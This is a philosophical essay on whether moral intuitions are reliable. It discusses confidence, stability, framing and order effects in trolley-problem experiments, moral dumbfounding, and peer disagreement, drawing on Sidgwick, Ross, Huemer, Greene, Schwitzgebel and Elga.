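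In *Moral Knowledge*, Huemer says that when appearances conflict, their relative strength determines which ones we keep. But killing the patient in Transplant can very clearly seem wrong to a convinced consequentialist who is confident that it isn't. Confidence can also be unstable. An angry man may be sure on Monday that his brother deserves no help and equally sure on Friday that he does. And a stable view can be easy to give up. Someone may think all his life that it is wrong to read a dead relative's letters, then drop the idea the first time his daughter asks whom it would hurt.

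### Wright's experiments

Critics of intuition often point out that people judge a case differently depending on which cases they read before it. Jonathan Weinberg adds that we have no good way to catch such errors. *A Modest Response to Empirical Skepticism about Intuitions* (2014) quotes his term "hopeless" for a fallible source of evidence that offers no decent way to detect and correct its mistakes.

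Jennifer Wright offered a way to identify mere reactions in *On intuitional stability* (2010). In her first experiment, undergraduates read four stories about knowledge in different orders, said whether the character in each knew something, and rated their confidence. Two stories were easy. A chemistry professor who has read in a leading journal that two cleaning products make a poisonous gas knows that they do. A man whose "special feeling" about coin tosses is right half the time doesn't know how the coin will land. The other two were harder. In one, a woman looks at the only real barn in an area full of fakes. In the other, a falling rock has rewired Charles's brain so that he always estimates the temperature correctly, though he doesn't know this has happened.

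The order of the stories made a large difference to people's answers about Charles. After the coin toss, 55 per cent said he knew the temperature, compared with 40 per cent after the chemistry professor and 26 per cent after the barn. In a second experiment, students read nine stories, some of them moral. A different version of the temperature story again produced a gap, this time between 84 and 57 per cent. People gave steadier answers to the clear cases and were more confident about them. Wright concluded that people have some introspective awareness of how stable their intuitions are, so they could use low confidence as a warning.

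This is encouraging, but much of the comparison is between easy cases and hard ones. People may be both confident and steady about the chemistry professor because the question is easy, and that wouldn't show that the most confident people are steadiest when a question is hard. The evidence for the order effect is also weaker than it first looked. When researchers repeated her first experiment with 740 people online, they again found that more people said Charles knew after reading the coin toss story than after the professor story (57 per cent against 41). But this time the barn story also raised the share who said he knew, and a repeat of the relevant part of her second experiment, with 555 people, found no significant effect of order. If answers about Charles are fairly stable after all, people's low confidence about him wrongly suggested that they weren't.

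*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist* gives another reason for caution. In that study, philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about a moral puzzle were no less susceptible to order effects than those who did not.

For moral cases there is more direct evidence about stability, though not about confidence. In one study, 288 adults, nearly all British, judged six dilemmas like Switch twice, about a week apart. On average, 14 per cent moved from one side of the scale to the other on each dilemma. Few of them seem to have been persuaded to change. People who changed their answer in the second week were more likely than others to change again in the third, and those who reported changing their minds after thought or discussion accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

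An unstable answer is not always a bad one, because a person may learn something from the first case that she applies to the second. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017) argues, partly for this sort of reason, that the usual inference from order effects to unreliability fails. But frequent reversals still limit how reliable someone can be, since two opposite answers to the same question can't both be right.

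### When errors repeat themselves

High stability gives no similar guarantee. Suppose a person answers the same yes-or-no question in two different weeks, with the same chance *a* of being right each time, and her errors in the second week are independent of her errors in the first. Her two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so they match with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If her answers to such questions match 86 per cent of the time, *a* is about 92 per cent. The equation also allows an *a* of about 8 per cent, so we also have to assume that she is right more often than not.

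The calculation fails if the same cause misleads her both times. A slaveholder who profits from slavery this week will profit from it next week too, so his answers will match almost every time, whether he is usually right or usually wrong. Stability is therefore evidence of reliability only when errors would tend to vary, as they do when they come from tiredness or a passing mood. Errors that come from custom, self-interest or early training tend to recur.

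Strength has a similar limitation. McMahan notes that many false common-sense beliefs about the physical world seem overwhelmingly obvious, yet most of us give them up when physics contradicts them, because physics has enabled us to predict and control nature. He thinks no moral theory has comparable authority, so we are understandably reluctant to give up a compelling intuition when a theory contradicts it. This is a good reason to keep the intuition for now, but the false physical beliefs felt just as obvious before physics corrected them.

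Nagel (2011), in *Intuitions and Experiments*, uses a psychological model by Asher Koriat to explain what the strength of an intuition indicates. On this model, a person feels surer of an answer when the considerations that come to mind consistently favour it. Someone asked for the capital of Australia may think of Sydney's size, harbour and opera house, all of which suggest the wrong answer. Since other people tend to think of the same things, a strong intuition is likely to be widely shared, but it is likely to be correct only where most people are right.

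This is a problem for Huemer, who treats strength and agreement as separate grounds for trusting an intuition. If people feel sure of a verdict because of considerations that everyone around them shares, their neighbours' agreement adds less support than it seems to.

Nagel still sees value in intuitions. Perception also produces strong, shared illusions, and people continue to trust their eyes. She argues that intuitions about knowledge come from our ordinary ability to work out what other people think and know. That ability is mostly reliable, partly because we use it to predict what people will do and can see when the predictions fail. Moral intuitions are harder to defend in this way because the consequences of a moral judgment may not show whether it was correct. Someone who judges that a promise no longer binds her may lose a friend whether she is right or wrong.

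### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

In 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy studied how people resist revising their moral judgments, in work they never formally published. They told people about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex while on holiday. The two use contraception, and nothing in the story suggests that anyone is hurt. The interviewer answered participants' objections, for example by reminding those who said a child might be deformed that the two had used contraception. Many ran out of reasons but still thought the act was wrong, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. According to Stanley (2019), 20 per cent of participants said at the start that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and only 32 per cent said so at the end.

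This alone need not trouble an intuitionist. Most people couldn't say why agony is bad either, and they would be right to go on believing it is after someone refuted a poor argument for it. If the participants had never based their verdict on the risk of a deformed child, removing that risk gave them little reason to change it. According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and Björklund also reported that a distracting mental task made people more dumbfounded but didn't change their judgments or make them easier to persuade. This suggests that finding reasons takes much more mental effort than holding on to the verdict.

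Other psychologists doubt that the participants lacked reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that people often don't believe the story's assurance that the act was harmless, or they think breaking a moral rule is wrong in itself. When the researchers set aside everyone who endorsed either kind of reason, only three of the remaining 14 people disapproved. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that people who tick a reason on a list may not have based their judgment on it. They set aside only people who had both endorsed a reason and mentioned it unprompted, and in two further studies they checked whether people applied the reason about harm consistently elsewhere. By this stricter standard, few people had a real harm-based reason, and the researchers again found dumbfounding.

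McHugh's standard seems too strict as a test of whether someone has a reason, because people are often inconsistent about reasons that do influence their judgments. Royzman's standard is probably too lenient, because people will accept almost any respectable reason for a view they already hold. Dumbfounding may well be real but less common than Haidt first suggested.

Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were more often dumbfounded about harmless but offensive acts than about harmful ones. But people could more easily justify a low opinion of the person who did such an act, since offensive behaviour is good evidence of someone's character. A participant who holds firm about Julie and Mark may therefore be mistaking a defensible view of them for a view about what they did.

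Holding firmly to a verdict is not a sign that it is a genuine intuition. Someone will keep her verdict after losing an argument if it never depended on the argument, but also if it comes from disgust or if she secretly doubts the facts of the case.

### What moral conviction adds

The social psychologist Linda Skitka studies another attitude, moral conviction, which she measures by asking how closely a person's position on an issue is connected to her core beliefs about right and wrong. In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Skitka, Bauman and Sargis found that it helped predict how much distance people wanted from anyone who disagreed with them, even after controlling statistically for how extreme, important and certain their attitudes were. For example, two voters can be equally sure about a tax, though only one may regard it as a moral matter.

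Moral conviction is closely linked to emotion. In an experiment that Daniel Wisneski and Skitka describe in *Moralization Through Moral Shock* (2017), looking at disgusting photographs of abortions strengthened people's moral convictions about abortion, and their disgust accounted for the change. Disgusting photographs of other things had no such effect, so the disgust had to concern the issue itself, unlike the disgust induced by hypnosis in Wheatley and Haidt's experiment. A photograph can still strengthen a conviction without giving the viewer a new argument, though some defenders of moral emotion would reply that it helped her see something.

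Skitka also finds that people tend to experience their moral convictions as facts, and to expect others to agree once they understand the situation. Imagined agreement is therefore poor evidence that an intuition is genuine. Sidgwick felt sure that a plain man would accept his principle of benevolence, and Ross expected his readers to share his view of promises. In *Opposing Torture* (2012), Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka put opponents of torture into what seemed to be an online discussion in which everyone else supported it. Those with stronger moral convictions gave way less. This is admirable if torture is wrong, but the same attitude would help a person with a mistaken conviction to resist people who are right.

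### Six correct judgments out of ten

A person's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often she is right. Suppose a woman makes ten moral judgments and is 90 per cent confident of each. If she is well calibrated, about nine should be correct. If only six are, her confidence is 30 percentage points higher than her accuracy. Bad luck probably doesn't explain the gap, since someone with a 90 per cent chance of being right each time would get six or fewer right in only about one in eighty sets of ten.

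That figure depends on her errors being independent, and in ethics they often aren't. If she wrongly believes that animal pain doesn't matter, she may misjudge farming, hunting, circuses and laboratory experiments. Her confidence could also be too high and still be useful. If she is right less often about judgments she holds with 60 per cent confidence than about her surer ones, she has reason to prefer the surer ones, though not to be as sure of them as she is.

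But nobody can score her without knowing which six are correct. A weather forecaster who gives a 90 per cent chance of rain can check the next day whether it rained. Courts can sometimes catch a witness in an error, and *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) found that an exposed error damages a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's. A confident moralist rarely runs this risk, because her audience has no agreed way to expose her errors.

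Robert Cummins based a general objection to intuitions on the difficulty of checking them independently. Galileo could test his telescope by pointing it at distant things on earth and then walking over to look at them. To test our intuitions in the same way, we would need some other access to the truth, and if we had that, we would hardly need the intuitions. In *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Irikefe attributes versions of this challenge to Cummins, Weinberg and Avner Baz. They conclude that we can't rule out that quirks of our own minds badly distort theories based on intuition.

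Every substitute for an answer key has a drawback. Checking the woman's confidence against a moral theory would show only how well it fits that theory. If Koriat's model applies to ethics, people are surest of the answers that most others give, so checking against majority opinion would make them seem well calibrated even where the majority is wrong. We could use cases that nobody disputes, such as torturing a child for fun, but someone who is rightly confident about those may still be overconfident about promises or abortion.

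We can sometimes detect overconfidence without knowing the right answer. Suppose ten people answer the same yes-or-no question, each with 90 per cent confidence, and they split six to four. At most six of them are right, so as a group they are overconfident by at least 30 percentage points. Similarly, one person can't reasonably be 90 per cent confident of each of two principles that contradict each other. Sidgwick was equally convinced of his two principles, so if they do conflict, he was too confident of at least one of them. But neither method can show that confidence is justified, since ten people who all agree may all be wrong.

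### Is doubt more informative than certainty?

Rawls used certitude to exclude guesses and confused verdicts. This limited use is easier to defend than the idea that feeling certain of a belief shows that it is true. Custom, self-interest and disgust, among other things, can make someone sure of a falsehood. If a person is unsure of a verdict even when all of these favour it, the verdict probably has little other support.

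Doubt can be more informative than confidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 60 of a person's 100 moral verdicts are correct and 40 are not. She is confident of 54 of the correct ones, and also of 30 of the incorrect ones, because prejudices usually feel certain too. Of the 84 verdicts she is confident about, 64 per cent are correct, which is only slightly better than the 60 per cent for all her verdicts. Of the 16 she doubts, only 38 per cent are correct, so she has a good reason not to build a theory on them.

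How well confidence picks out genuine intuitions depends on how often a person feels sure of her prejudices and how often she doubts her genuine intuitions. If most of her prejudices felt shaky, her confidence in a verdict would be quite good evidence that it was a genuine intuition. If she were an anxious person who doubted everything, she could learn very little from her doubts. Doubt can also be the first step towards a better moral view. Someone in a slaveholding town who had always been sure that slavery was just might at first have had only a faint, wavering sense that it wasn't. She would have been wrong to dismiss that sense because it was faint, though she would have needed to think further before relying on it.

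## Does reflection produce better moral judgments than haste?

If someone in a slaveholding town has only a faint sense that slavery is wrong, an intuitionist will advise her to reflect on the proposition itself, leaving aside for the moment what her neighbours would say. She should get its terms clear, for example by asking whether prisoners who are made to work count as slaves. She should also imagine cases, such as a kind owner or an owner who is her own father, and notice whether slavery still seems wrong. In a passage Bedke quotes, Broad says that a sufficiently intelligent person could see a self-evident proposition to be true by "merely inspecting it and reflecting on its terms". John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau have recently revived a similar idea of Price's. They think that a person who considers what it is to protect one's children from lethal danger can see that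 there is always strong moral reason to do it.

Taking a long time is not enough for this kind of reflection. A man can brood for a week over a neighbour's insult and never ask what the neighbour did wrong. Building an argument is not enough either, since a barrister can build a good one without considering whether its conclusion strikes her as true. And someone who already understands a proposition well may need only a moment to reflect on it. Many psychologists divide thinking into a fast system and a slow one, but reflection therefore fits neither. It takes effort and attention, as slow thinking does, but it can end in a judgment the person has not inferred. Psychologists have mostly compared slow judgments with fast ones, so their experiments test the intuitionist's advice only indirectly.

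### Distraction, hurry and arithmetic

Joshua Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgment inspired many of these experiments. Greene proposed that the thought of pushing the man in Footbridge sets off a quick emotional reaction, which leads most people to reject pushing him. On his theory, those who accept pushing him have overcome the reaction by slower reasoning about the number of lives. Turning the trolley in Switch sets off little or no such reaction. Psychologists call a verdict in favour of saving more lives "utilitarian", and a verdict in favour of respecting a right or duty "deontological".

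In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged dilemmas like Footbridge and dilemmas like Switch. According to Quinlan and Cohen's *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), dilemmas like Footbridge produced more activity in regions then associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex, while those like Switch produced more in regions associated with working memory. People were also much slower to approve of acts like pushing the man than to answer the other dilemmas. The researchers took this delay as a sign that approving conflicted with people's emotions.

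Quinlan and Cohen object that the scans compared dilemmas rather than verdicts, and so provided no evidence that people who would push the man used different parts of their brains from people who wouldn't. Greene's team also assumed that anyone who approved of pushing him had weighed up the lives, but a participant might have answered carelessly or had a reason that belongs to neither theory. Kahane (2012) found that counterintuitive verdicts, whether utilitarian or deontological, were harder to reach and were associated with activity in a brain region that may reflect emotional conflict. Greene's results may therefore have had more to do with going against an intuition than with favouring the greater good.

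Greene and colleagues then tested whether distraction interferes with utilitarian judgments. In 2008 they gave 82 students dilemmas like Footbridge and compared judgments made with and without a second task that required attention to digits. According to the summary in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, the extra task slowed utilitarian judgments but not others. This fits the theory, but a delay doesn't show that the distraction changed anyone's judgment.

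Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene tried to encourage reflection instead. In a 2012 study, they had some participants take the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short sums with tempting wrong answers, before the dilemmas. In one sum, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants who had just done the sums gave more utilitarian verdicts, as the theory predicts, though one sample had only 92 people and another only 72.

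Others have looked for such effects without success. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) found that neither time pressure nor a distracting task affected people's moral judgments. In *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, Rehren (2024) pooled 68 studies, with 14,003 participants, in which experimenters distracted people, tired them out, told them to think carefully or controlled how long they took. On average, conditions that favoured deliberate thought produced slightly more utilitarian verdicts, but the difference was not statistically significant, even in an analysis limited to dilemmas like Footbridge.

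A negligible average could still hide real effects on particular questions. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which those who had to decide quickly cared more about dividing money equally and less about increasing the total. Hurry made no difference to their views on transactions that many people find repugnant. Instructions to reflect can also have the opposite effect from the one Greene predicted. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about reasons made people more responsive to moral norms but no more responsive to consequences. By contrast, *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) linked reasoning to utilitarian verdicts. But people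 who reason well may differ from others in many ways, so this link doesn't show what would happen if the same person thought for longer.

Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The intuitive greater good*, tested this more directly by taking two answers from each person. Participants first answered a dilemma against a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little chance to deliberate, and then reconsidered it for as long as they liked. Most of those who ended with a utilitarian verdict had given it straight away, whereas Greene's original theory predicts that they would typically have started with a deontological one. *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), a commentary on De Neys's later work, accepts that trolley dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one, but still defends the claim that two distinct processes are involved, chiefly because of evidence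 from brain damage.

### Is the slower verdict the better one?

Even if a minute's thought did persuade many people to push the man, their judgment would have improved only if pushing him is right. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, argues that it is a mistake to treat deliberate thinking as correct by definition. We can show that people who slow down do better on the bat-and-ball problem because we know that the ball costs five cents. Footbridge has no agreed answer, and anyone who counts the utilitarian verdict as a success has already assumed that pushing is right. Greene and Peter Singer also argue against the deontological verdict on the basis of its evolutionary origins, but that argument doesn't depend on how long people think.

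Extra time can also make a judgment worse. A woman who regrets promising to lend her brother money may see immediately that she ought to keep her word, and then decide after an hour that she never quite promised. Sidgwick found real qualifications to the rule about promises by thinking hard about it. We can't tell from the hour she spent thinking whether she has found another such qualification or invented an excuse.

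Intuitionists might reply, correctly, that these experimenters didn't measure how well participants understood the question, which is what reflection is supposed to improve. But then the experiments don't support the intuitionists' advice either.

Inconsistent answers are easier to assess because they reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. If a person calls an act wrong under one description and right under another, and both descriptions state the same facts, one of the verdicts must be false. We can therefore ask whether people make fewer such errors when they reflect.

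### Five saved or one killed

Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill (1996) described trolley cases to people in different words. Bedke reports that some participants read that throwing the switch would result in the death of one innocent person, and on average they slightly disagreed with throwing it. Others read that it would result in five innocent people being saved, and on average they slightly agreed. In further studies, Petrinovich and O'Neill presented three trolley cases in one order or the reverse, and participants approved of an act more strongly when it came first than when it came last.

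The order in which cases are read also affects professional philosophers. People who read Footbridge first usually condemn pushing the man, and then judge turning the trolley more harshly than they otherwise would. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that effects like this were about as large for philosophers as for two comparison groups. They then asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62 per cent of the philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with only 46 per cent of those who had read Footbridge first. Some of them had apparently chosen a principle to fit verdicts that the order had influenced.

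Schwitzgebel and Cushman later tested whether reflection would help in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to variants of each case or to different descriptions of it. This half also had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They typically took 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the other half.

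These instructions are closer to what intuitionists mean by reflection than a mere delay is, and they did affect people's ratings. Participants who had reflected were less likely to rate their two trolley cases as equally good or bad (39 per cent compared with 54). But they seemed just as influenced by the order of the cases. Among all participants who judged both Switch and pushing the man, 24 per cent rated the two acts equally if they read Switch first, and 45 per cent if they read it second. The researchers found no sign that reflection narrowed this gap.

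Reflection didn't reduce the effects of wording either. One case concerned a disease that was expected to kill 800 people. Participants could choose a programme that would save 200 of them, or one with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of how many people would die. The researchers combined the answers with those to a similar case about a nuclear accident that was expected to kill 600:

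| Participants | Chose the gamble when they read how many would die | Chose the gamble when they read how many would be saved |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% |

These choices might be more reasonable than they look. David Mandel suggests that people understand "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die". If so, the certain option sounds better when it is worded in terms of lives saved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that this reading should affect a second case as much as the first, but people were more evenly divided about the second case when they had already seen one with the opposite wording.

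In the later study, philosophers were about equally likely to endorse double effect whichever trolley case they read first (59 per cent if it was Switch, 62 per cent otherwise). The conditions differed somewhat from those of the 2012 study, but the failure to repeat its result still makes it less clear that reading order can change a philosopher's principles.

### Does expertise protect philosophers?

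Some philosophers respond to experiments on ordinary people with the expertise defence, which holds that philosophical training protects their own intuitions from irrelevant influences. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better.

One study gave philosophers and non-philosophers a story in which someone can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 53 per cent thought the shooter had a duty to do it when the story called him "Jim", but only 19 per cent did when it was about "you". Philosophers were no less influenced by the wording, but they shifted the other way, from 9 per cent for "Jim" to 36 per cent for "you". Bedke notes, however, that Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2022) failed to reproduce this bias. The change from "Jim" to "you" may be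 relevant anyway, because a reader knows things about herself that she doesn't know about Jim, such as whether she could shoot accurately.

Horvath and Wiegmann discuss the expertise defence in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They tested five well-known biases on expert ethicists and laypeople. The ethicists also showed some of the biases, but had a slight advantage in some cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no such advantage. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated their two trolley cases equally when Switch came first, and 56 per cent did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. The order of the cases may have affected the specialists more only by chance, but they didn't appear to be immune to it.

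Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by this, and still suspect that a sufficiently expert philosopher would resist such effects. They would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on trolley cases, to change her mind about the cases because of the order in which she read them. This seems likely, but she might resist because she remembered her published view, whether or not it was correct.

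### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument from framing

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that framing effects, in which he includes effects of order, show that we need to confirm moral intuitions before we rely on them. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in roughly this form:

1. If our moral intuitions are unreliable in certain circumstances, and we ought to know it, then in those circumstances they are not justified unless we confirm them by inference.
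2. Moral intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where they are subject to framing effects.
3. They are subject to framing effects in many circumstances, and we ought to know this.
4. Therefore, in those circumstances, our moral intuitions are not justified unless we confirm them by inference.

Demaree-Cotton objects to the second premise. If a change of wording altered only one verdict in a hundred, people could still rely on their verdicts. Sinnott-Armstrong therefore has to show that framing is likely to determine what a person believes, but she argues he only assumes this.

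Demaree-Cotton estimates how likely framing is to change a moral judgment by comparing groups who judged the same thing under different frames. In a study by Haidt and Jonathan Baron, Nick lies about a fault in a car he is selling. Among participants who read about a stranger buying the car before they read about a friend buying it, 88 per cent judged the lie to the friend to be worse. Among those who read about the friend first, 66 per cent did. Demaree-Cotton infers that a randomly chosen participant had a 22 per cent chance of judging differently if the order had changed. On average across the studies she collected, she finds that about 80 per cent of judgments would have stayed the same under a different frame. Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that a belief is unjustified if its chance of error is as high as 45 per cent, but Demaree-Cotton doubts that framing effects are large enough to show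 that moral judgments are unjustified by this standard.

This average measures how many verdicts stay the same when the frame changes, not how many are true. Suppose a fifth of people would answer a yes-or-no question differently under another frame. Each of them is wrong under one of the two frames, so if people see the frames equally often, at least 10 per cent of all answers will be wrong. The other four fifths give the same answer under both frames, but that answer could be wrong.

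Her method can also miss changes. If a new order turned 30 people in 100 against an act and 10 others in favour of it, 40 verdicts would have changed, but the total on each side would change by only 20. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore tested the same people under different frames, and conclude that their results strengthen the case against reliability. Experiments like this have to allow for people who would have changed their answers anyway, as some of the British adults did when they judged the same dilemmas a week apart.

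Outside the laboratory, several frames may also influence a person's judgment at once. If three frames worked independently and each left 80 per cent of verdicts unchanged, only about 51 per cent would remain unchanged by all three. Demaree-Cotton considers this possibility and says that, as far as she knows, nobody has investigated how frames combine.

She has a stronger reply to the claim that moral intuitions in general are unreliable. Most of these studies used strange dilemmas about which people have no settled view, and even among trolley cases the effects vary greatly. In one study, 94 per cent of people thought it acceptable to turn the trolley when they read the cases in one order, and 78 per cent when they read them in the other. The share who thought it acceptable to push the man did not differ significantly (46 or 48 per cent). Research outside ethics suggests that framing matters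 less when people hold strong attitudes. Shafer-Landau is confident, probably rightly, that no change of wording could alter his belief that it is wrong to torture a child.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald and colleagues, 2021) has since pooled 109 articles and found that positive or negative wording had a moderate effect, which became small after correction for publication bias. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) argues that even a small effect could be a problem. It responds to Joshua May, who thinks that framing alters only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly. Even if he is right, a person still needs some way to tell whether the judgment she is about to rely on belongs to that minority.

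### Changes of degree and prima facie duties

Many framing studies ask participants to rate how good or bad an act is, and a rating can change without the verdict changing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman used a scale from 1, "extremely morally good", to 7, "extremely morally bad". Someone who moves from 2 to 3 still approves of the act, though less warmly. This reply doesn't cover every result, because the order of presentation also influenced people's answers to the yes-or-no question of whether two acts are equally bad.

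Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that moral philosophers have to take account of framing even if it alters only the strength of intuitions. Such effects are especially awkward for Huemer, who thinks we should keep the stronger of two conflicting intuitions. If the order of two cases determines which intuition is stronger, it could also determine which one a philosopher gives up. However, a rating of how bad an act is doesn't measure how clearly it seems bad, since someone may find it perfectly clear that a small lie is only slightly wrong.

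Followers of Ross can accept much of the evidence, because most experimenters asked what someone ought to do all things considered, and Ross claimed to know only prima facie duties. The wording might change a participant's mind about turning the trolley without making her doubt that killing counts against it. James Andow tested intuitions about moral relevance in a 2018 study, and Dabbagh reports in *Intuitions about moral relevance* that framing did not affect them. Dabbagh nonetheless thinks the findings were not entirely satisfying for intuitionists.

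This defence protects Ross's principles better than it protects verdicts about what to do. It is less useful to Huemer, who also starts from judgments about particular cases, or to anyone who has to decide what to do when duties conflict. Framing may also sometimes affect beliefs about what is morally relevant. The principle of double effect concerns whether it matters that someone dies as a means or as a side effect. The 2012 study found that reading order influenced philosophers' views on this principle, though the later study did not find this effect.

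Bedke also doubts that these experiments measure intuitions. Petrinovich and O'Neill asked people whether they approved of an act, which need not reveal whether any moral proposition seemed true to them. Even a question about permissibility elicits a judgment, which may differ from the person's intuition, as a consequentialist's judgment about Transplant does. But the survey *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* points out that some people take their intuitions at face value when they make judgments. If framing changes what these people judge, it probably also changes what seems true to them.

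If wording changed people's judgments but not their intuitions, the error would have to arise between the intuition and the judgment. In some cases reflection might cause it, as when a participant looks for a reason to treat two trolley cases alike and finds one only because of the order in which she read them. Intuitionists could then say that her intuitions were sound, but they would have less reason to advise her to reflect on them.

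## When does disagreement among thoughtful people count against an intuition?

Someone who can't count on reflection to reveal her mistakes can still compare her verdicts with other people's. Sidgwick's fourth condition requires this of her, and *Methods of Ethics* supports it with a short argument:

1. Truth is the same for all minds, so if it is true that promises bind, this is true for everyone.
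2. If one person affirms a proposition and another denies it, there must therefore be an error somewhere.
3. Suppose the person who affirms it has no more reason to suspect the other mind of error than her own.
4. Then comparing the two judgments reduces her, for the time being, to neutrality.

A relativist could reject the first step, but an intuitionist who thinks moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes can't. The third step matters most in practice, because the argument doesn't work against someone who can explain why the other person went wrong.

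Sidgwick says that someone who disagrees with an equally careful thinker alternates between affirming a proposition and being neutral about it, which is very different from scientific certainty. For example, when Ross thinks about promises, it strikes him that they bind independently of the good they do. But when he remembers that Sidgwick thought about them just as carefully and found that the duty needed a justification, he has to admit that he could be the one who is mistaken.

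Sidgwick calls the absence of such disagreement a "negative condition" of certainty, but he does not treat agreement as proof. He grants that general consent is practically the only evidence most people have for their most important beliefs. But someone who accepts a proposition only because others do has not seen for herself that it is true. Even scientific experts rely largely on one another, and Sidgwick says they do so because they believe their colleagues have examined the evidence themselves. Agreement is therefore much weaker evidence when people have merely repeated what they heard.

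### Two judges and one question

Suppose that Ruth and Omar answer the same yes-or-no question, and that yes and no are equally likely at the outset. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Both will be right 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore 0.64 / 0.68, or about 94 per cent. If they disagree, yes and no are again equally likely.

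Now suppose that Ruth is right 90 per cent of the time and Omar 70 per cent. When they disagree, the chance that Ruth is right is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34,

or about 79 per cent. She should keep her view, but with less confidence than the 90 per cent she had before she heard Omar's.

If Ruth and Omar are each right 80 per cent of the time but Omar always copies Ruth, the chance that they are right when they agree remains 80 per cent. If he copies her half the time and otherwise judges independently, agreement raises it only to about 86 per cent. But if they are equally reliable, Ruth alone must be right as often as Omar alone is, however much they have in common. When they disagree, the odds are therefore even, whether or not he often copies her. This is a good reason for Sidgwick to ask for the absence of dissent. Agreement among people who share an upbringing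 may add little evidence, but dissent from one of them counts as much as dissent from an equally reliable person raised elsewhere.

Independence matters even more in large groups. Imagine that 100 people are each right 60 per cent of the time and split 70 to 30. If they all judged independently, the odds in favour of the majority would be more than ten million to one. If they had instead adopted the views of ten independent teachers, with ten followers each, there would be only seven independent judgments against three, and the odds would be about five to one. Moral philosophers who have read the same books and discussed the same cases are probably between these extremes.

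### Should both sides give way?

Two people are epistemic peers on a question when they are equally well informed about it and equally likely to judge it correctly. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) imagines two friends who study the same statistics and reports on whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s. They regard each other as peers but reach opposite conclusions. Elga thinks each should give the other's assessment the same weight as her own. Philosophers call this the equal weight view. It is the best-known form of conciliation, the view that people should move their opinions toward those of peers who disagree with them.

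Elga argues that the alternative is absurd. Suppose the friends disagree about 100 questions, and one of them always thinks it 70 per cent likely that she is right. She will expect to have been right about 70 of the questions and her friend about 30. She could then conclude that she is the better judge, though nobody has checked any of the answers. To avoid this, Elga says, she should use the probability she would have given, before considering the disputed question, to her being right if they disagreed in this way. If her friend is a peer, that probability is 50 per cent. The rule also applies to the many cases in which people are not exactly equal, and it gives Ruth her 79 per cent against the less reliable Omar.

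The equal weight view has consequences that Elga himself calls unwelcome. A philosopher's peers usually take many different positions on any difficult question, so she might have to suspend judgment on nearly everything that interests her. If she had 99 peers, her own careful thought would count for only a hundredth of the total, so she might as well poll them instead. David Christensen, another defender of conciliation, accepts such results more readily. He takes widespread disagreement as a sign that we are in "benighted conditions" (quoted in Sherman 2014, *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*).

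Elga replies that people who disagree deeply about morality seldom have to count each other as peers. McGlynn (2007) describes an example in which Ann and Beth, who come from opposite ends of the political spectrum, disagree about abortion. Ann admires Beth's intelligence and education. But they also disagree about many related matters, such as whether human beings have souls, and Ann thinks Beth has been wrong about most of them. So Ann would not have expected Beth to be right about abortion if they disagreed.

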